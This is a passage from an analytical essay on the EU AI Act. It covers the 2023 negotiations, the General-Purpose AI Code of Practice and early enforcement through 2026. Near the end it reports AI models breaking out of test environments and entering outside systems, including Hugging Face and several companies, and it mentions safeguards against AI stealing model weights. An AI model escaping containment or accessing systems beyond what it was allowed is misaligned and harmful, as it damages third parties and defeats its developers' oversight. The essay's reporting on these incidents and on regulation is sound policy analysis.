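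That suspicion was understandable, since Mistral cofounder Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022, was leading the company's lobbying, according to Meyer. Germany had similar ties to industry through its government's support for Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch.

Given Zenner's odds, "almost sank" is a fair description of mid-November, but Germany and Italy were also blocking the rules then. France stands out more for what it did after the December deal, when it sought better protection for trade secrets, lighter high-risk obligations and a review of the threshold for systemic risk. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) calls it the most reluctant country. France agreed to support the text on 2 February 2024, while maintaining its conditions, after Germany and Italy had lifted their reservations.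 By then it probably had too few allies to stop the law.

### Csernatoni on lobbying and exemptions

Csernatoni wrote less about the negotiations than Pouget and focused more on surveillance. In January 2024, *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* (Csernatoni 2024) mentioned only the "political consensus" of December and warned of growing AI nationalism and fragmentation within the EU. Her March paper adds that Parliament had wanted a full ban on facial recognition but softened its position after demands from countries such as France. It also says late changes allowed police to use the technology on recorded video without a judge's approval. The adopted Act does require authorisation for this, but an administrative authority can grant it.

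Csernatoni made her strongest claims a year later in *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025), where she wrote that big tech, industry and member states "continuously and successfully lobbied for more flexibility". Her main example is Article 2, which excludes national security from the Act. She argues that the exclusion effectively lets governments use AI for mass surveillance, for instance at protests or borders, and attributes such changes mainly to a coalition led by France.

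On security, the outcome of the talks largely supports her. Agence Europe judged that the Council had the upper hand, since Parliament gave up a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places and accepted exceptions for terrorist threats and serious crimes. However, surveillance outside the AI Act is still subject to national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, so Parliament had limited room to regulate it.

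"Successfully" is too strong for foundation models, because the three governments wanted no binding rules and no second tier, and the Act has both. It is also unclear whether the large American companies wanted strict rules. The governments Pouget described suspected that they did, but Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, complained of companies that wanted to "let developers self-regulate" (Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). Six technology industry groups wrote to the negotiators on 27 November, including CCIA and BSA, whose members include some of the largest American firms. They asked for "a process of co-regulation" and opposed extra copyright requirements, which is hard to reconcile with wanting strict rules to keep out competitors.

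## General-purpose models and the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

The December 2023 compromise set binding rules for general-purpose models but left most of the detail for later. In March 2024 Pouget and Zuhdi argued that product-safety standards, the EU's usual way of supplying such detail, would suit these models even less than they suited other AI.

Such standards start from a product's intended use and any misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. General-purpose models lack this starting point. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-4 simply to predict the next word in a text. Because developers can't list every use in advance, discussions of risk had focused on problems that could arise in any use, such as hate speech or leaked personal data. Pouget and Zuhdi thought it would be hard to turn such general worries into something an inspector could verify. Much of the work would fall to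 "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model.

General-purpose models are also harder to test than most AI. Their training data includes books, code, websites, images and video, in quantities that are hard to scrutinise. Similar prompts can produce very different answers, and the models produce false statements that sound confident. Regulators who had approved narrow medical AI would have much less evidence for judging a general-purpose model used in a hospital.

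The law called for developers to use "state of the art" measures against risk, and nobody had agreed what those were. The Commission had said the phrase means well-established techniques, not experimental ones. But the safety policies that the British government collected from leading developers for its 2023 AI Safety Summit differed widely. Pouget and Zuhdi asked whether any existing technique was both proven and good enough.

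They wanted standards bodies to clarify how far existing standards apply to general-purpose models, perhaps in technical reports. Such reports are quicker to produce than standards, which often take more than five years to update. They also proposed a standard set of information about a model for every downstream developer, covering its training data, potential biases and performance, along with guidelines for evaluating the model before building on it.

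The Carnegie analysis pointed to medical devices as an example for the guidelines. Under the standard IEC 62304, a manufacturer that puts off-the-shelf or open-source software into a device has to assess whether that software is safe, starting with the documentation its developer supplies. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and testing.

Finally, they proposed that the Commission encourage CEN and CENELEC to work with two industry groups. The Frontier Model Forum consists of a few leading developers, and the AI Alliance has a broader membership. These companies knew the most about the models, but the proposal is in tension with Pouget's earlier fear that industry influence would produce weak standards.

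### Nine months of drafting

The EU used a code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, led the drafting from September 2024 and released drafts in November, December and March. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a form where developers could record information about their models. It contained two commitments for all developers and sixteen more for those whose models pose systemic risk. It included no key performance indicators for outsiders to measure, and the drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final version.

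The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few developers with the most advanced models.

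### Csernatoni on the codes and the deregulatory turn

None of the main articles on the AI Act by Pouget, Zuhdi and Csernatoni focuses on the code. Pouget and Zuhdi wrote theirs before drafting began. In May 2025, when the March draft was the latest version, Csernatoni wrote half a sentence on the subject, saying that the new AI codes "focus more on help and support than on firm restraints", but did not examine the drafts. She listed this among signs that the EU was retreating from regulation, along with stalled enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

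Csernatoni's main evidence for the retreat is the Commission's decision in 2025 to abandon the proposed AI liability directive. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, by relieving them of part of the burden of proving how the system had caused the harm. She argues that without it victims have "risks without rights", particularly in cases of discrimination or purely financial loss. This is a little strong, since the directive never became law and victims kept whatever remedies they already had under national and product liability rules. But the AI Act mainly governs how systems reach the market, and the directive would have dealt with what happens after someone is harmed.

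She attributes the change of direction to fear of falling behind the United States and China. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had blamed restrictive and inconsistent regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told Europeans to ease their technology rules.

Csernatoni thinks money and infrastructure matter more. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States, and three American companies hold nearly 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. She wants more public investment and European alternatives to American cloud providers. But she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off entrepreneurs and investors. That makes regulation a bigger part of the problem than she implies elsewhere.

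The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, which supports her view of the general direction, but it kept the general-purpose rules on schedule.

### What the code gives a company that builds on a model

The code took about a quarter of the three years that a standard usually takes, so it met Pouget and Zuhdi's wish for something quicker. It also came close to their idea of standard information about each model. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) present a Model Documentation Form whose items include licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to document everything on the form but lets them use their own format.

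Annex XII of the Act entitles downstream companies to know how to integrate a model, what types of data the developer used, where the data came from and how the developer curated it. The methods the developer used to detect bias in the data appear only in Annex XI, which lists what regulators can request. A company that builds hiring software on GPT-4 would learn roughly what went into the model, but it has no explicit right to learn how OpenAI checked for bias, which Pouget and Zuhdi had wanted such companies to know. It could still argue for more, because the Act also requires developers to give downstream companies a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations.

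The code has no real counterpart to IEC 62304, because it binds only the model's developer. If the documentation is poor, a medical device manufacturer has to do more testing itself. The hiring company can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for this purpose, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Independent experts wrote the code, and developers commented on the drafts. This was probably better than Pouget and Zuhdi's proposal for working with industry, since the experts could use the companies' knowledge without having to reach consensus with them, which a standards committee would have had to do.

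### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers. It has to justify the tiers, describe the safeguards it would need at each one, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Under Commitment 4, quoted in the institute's *AI Act Documents*, the signatory sets the criteria and decides whether to go ahead.

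A developer might define three tiers for hacking. In the lowest, a model can explain known security flaws. In the middle tier it can help an expert write a working attack, and in the highest it can break into a well-defended network on its own. If the developer considers the highest tier acceptable only when access is limited to vetted customers, it has to restrict access before releasing a model that tests place in that tier. A competitor with an equally capable model might draw its tiers differently and offer the model to everyone. It would have to justify those tiers to the AI Office, which could object, but the code sets no limit that both companies must respect. The draft standard on risk management takes the same approach to high-risk systems.

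Csernatoni's description fits this part of the code quite well, but it fits the procedures less well. Signatories have to keep evaluating their models during development and after release, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could make AI safer if enough companies adopted the code. The procedures also partly address the lack of an intended use, because developers have to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software into which others may build the model. Signatories promise to apply the state of the art, but it is still not settled, and they acknowledge in the same chapter that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

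Some developers had the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, which he said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach.

This argument has some merit. The Act tells developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't mention forecasting when those models will reach the next tier of risk. But signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that refuses can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Csernatoni and Kaplan could both be partly right, since a code can demand a great deal of paperwork and still let companies set their own limits.

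The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules on systemic risk. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold for training compute within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for developers to contest their classification. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

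### Signatories and the first months of enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that France and Germany had tried to shield from binding rules in 2023. xAI is listed for the safety chapter only. Meta is absent, and so are leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. (The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in July 2026 belong to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

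Signing the code mainly gives providers more predictability. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

The AI Office could not enforce the rules during the first year they applied. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". This is a first-hand account, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with regulators. It supports Csernatoni's "help and support" better than the text of the safety chapter does.

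On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies up to 3 percent of their annual turnover. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which the chairs had asked for.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people, or AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published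 the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can be fined if it still doesn't answer.

The first serious test of the rules came from accidents in the laboratories. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google later said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

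Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about the incidents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

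The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October. The code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, is clearer because its safety chapter covers risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so it may have to establish how far the research exemption goes before it can enforce that commitment against either company.
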